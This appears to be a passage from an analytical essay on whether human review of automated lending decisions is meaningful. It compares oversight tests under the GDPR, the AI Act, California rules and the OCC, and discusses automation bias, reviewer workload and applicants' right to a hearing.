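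An examiner has limited power to act on the warning. Under rules that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand for correction, only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. A reviewer who signs off on wrongful approvals might eventually create such a risk, but wrongful denials cost the bank little. To act on those denials, an examiner would probably need to find a breach of another law, such as an inaccurate adverse action notice or unlawful discrimination.

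According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework also suggests that after a failure a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each of them and have someone independent confirm that it has finished the work. For systematic lending errors, this would help more than reviewing individual complaints, because it would reach refused applicants who never learned that the model was wrong.

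### What makes a review meaningful

Most of these tests check whether the reviewer has enough information, the right skills and the power to change the result. The table compares the tests, drawing on the Article 22 guidelines that the European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 and on the summary of the OCC's test in the National Law Review.

| Test | Information | Competence | Time | Authority |
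|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | All relevant data | Required | Not mentioned | To change the decision |
| AI Act | Enough to understand the system and its output | Competence and training | Not mentioned, but the lender must give "support" | To disregard or reverse the output |
| California | The output and other relevant information | Ability to interpret the output | Not mentioned | To make or change the decision |
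| OCC framework | Required | Expertise | Perhaps part of "capacity" | To reject, modify or halt |

The tests obviously omit the time a reviewer has for each file. Suppose a lender gives a trained underwriter the full file and full authority, but expects her to decide 400 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. She could satisfy most of the tests on paper without having time to read the bank statements. A court could treat such a quick review as a token gesture, but an explicit time requirement would be easier to enforce because the lender's software already records when she opens and closes each file.

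A reviewer can also have authority formally but not in practice. For example, an underwriter may be free to override the model but have to write a page of justification each time, while agreeing takes one click. A regulator should therefore read the reviewer's job description and also compare how much work it takes to agree with the model and to override it.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its employees had made the decisions, but the court found that the company had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not established how qualified the employees were, and they had not spoken to the drivers. A court could ask for similar evidence from a lender that says a person is involved in its automated decisions.

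A reviewer can pass all these tests and still miss most errors. Paul, the hypothetical reviewer who caught one of 30 errors, might have ten years' experience, the complete file, plenty of time and full authority. He would fail the EDPS's standard, under which human involvement must improve the decisions, but a lender can apply that standard only if it measures his detection and false-override rates. The other tests cover conditions that make good review possible. Legislators probably chose them because they are easier to check.

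### Objections to mandatory oversight

Ben Green, who ran the early experiment with Yiling Chen on loan and bail predictions, believes such requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some protect staff discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

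He argues that the evidence suggests people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them, because they do not reliably recognise bad recommendations and may introduce errors of their own. He also argues that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, because a reviewer is supposedly there to correct the mistakes. The agency and its supplier can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

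The OCC's tiers show how this could happen in lending. Suppose a bank plans to let an AI agent decide on loans in real time, a top-tier use. The bank then adds an employee who must approve each decision, and argues that the agent only supports her. The use may now seem to belong in a lower tier, and the bank may feel justified in testing it less. But if the employee approves everything, the bank has the same agent with weaker controls, so evidence that her review is effective matters as much as her presence.

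Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. For a private lender, a regulator would have to take the public's place. The lender could supply the evidence by testing reviewers on files with known errors.

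His first step is too pessimistic for lending as a whole. Bank risk managers and well-informed loan evaluators seem to have improved decisions in some of the studies described earlier. But these gains depended on the reviewers' incentives and information, which a general duty to involve a person does not guarantee. The evidence therefore supports his proposal, though it only partly supports his view of reviewers. Dropping the duty before anything replaces it is also risky, because lenders might keep the flawed model and remove the person.

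Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Article 14 requires the supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but they point out that the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The supplier has little control over the setting, and awareness may not be enough to change behaviour. They ask whether the act should regulate the risk of the bias directly instead of requiring awareness.

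Suppose a software company sells a bank a credit model with a warning about relying on it too much. The bank then gives each analyst 80 files a day and displays their progress on a screen. The company has helped the analysts to be aware of automation bias, but the bank has given them strong reasons to ignore the warning. Article 26 requires the bank to choose competent staff and support them, but does not specifically require it to reduce automation bias. This division of duties between company and bank matters less when a bank builds its own model, because it then has both sets of duties.

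Enforcement is difficult too. An authority can easily check whether analysts attended a training course, but it can't tell from one mistaken approval whether an analyst relied too much on the model or misjudged the applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both suppliers and users accountable. The standards should also cover the opposite mistake of rejecting correct recommendations, which Article 14 does not name. A warning about automation bias could make reviewers more suspicious of every recommendation and raise their false-override rate.

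### A hearing and an accountable person

These objections mostly judge review by whether it makes decisions more accurate. A human reviewer can also give applicants a hearing, where they can explain a gap in employment, ask why it matters and get an answer from someone responsible for the decision. Many people would want this even if the decision stayed the same, for the same reason they want a judge to listen before ruling against them.

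In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley report an experiment in which students had to meet a goal that the experimenter set for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand considered the procedure the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say. Applicants may therefore value a hearing before the credit decision more than one afterwards, but still value a later hearing more than none.

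The result also supports Green's worry. If people feel better treated after a hearing that cannot change the outcome, a lender could use such hearings to make wrongful refusals more acceptable. Applicants have reason to trust a hearing only if the reviewer can change the decision and sometimes does. The students in the laboratory had much less at stake than a loan applicant who needs a car to get to work.

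Holding a reviewer accountable is also valuable only if she has some control. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little influence over it. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each file would be in this position. She can reasonably be held responsible for not reading a payslip if she had time to, but the managers who chose the model, the cutoff and her workload should answer for the rest.

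In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one. The seasonal workers in the earlier example, whose risk the model slightly overstated, illustrate his point. Each of them could speak at a hearing, but most would still be refused. They need the model corrected, and a right to individual review does not provide that.

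A lender can provide both protections, and does not have to pause every application to give applicants a fair procedure. Applicants who receive the loan they asked for rarely want a hearing, and those who are refused can have one afterwards, if they are told the reasons and can reach a person with the power to approve the loan.

Applicants' requests for review can also help reviewers find mistakes. Suppose 50 of a lender's 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 20% of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review and 4% of the others do, the reviewer sees 48 files. Ten of them, or 21%, are wrong refusals, about four times the 5% rate among all refusals. The reviewer won't see the other 40 wrong refusals unless the lender also samples uncontested ones.

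How much the ten gain depends on how quickly the lender responds. With the earlier values for refusals, including the applicant's loss, a next-day review that recovers 90% of the harm is worth its cost if more than about 14% of the files are wrong. If the review takes three months and recovers only 20%, more than about 45% of the files must be wrong. The GDPR gives a company one month to say what it has done about a request for human intervention, which the company can extend to three months for complex cases. A lender that uses the full period can comply with the law and still respond long after the car has been sold to someone else.
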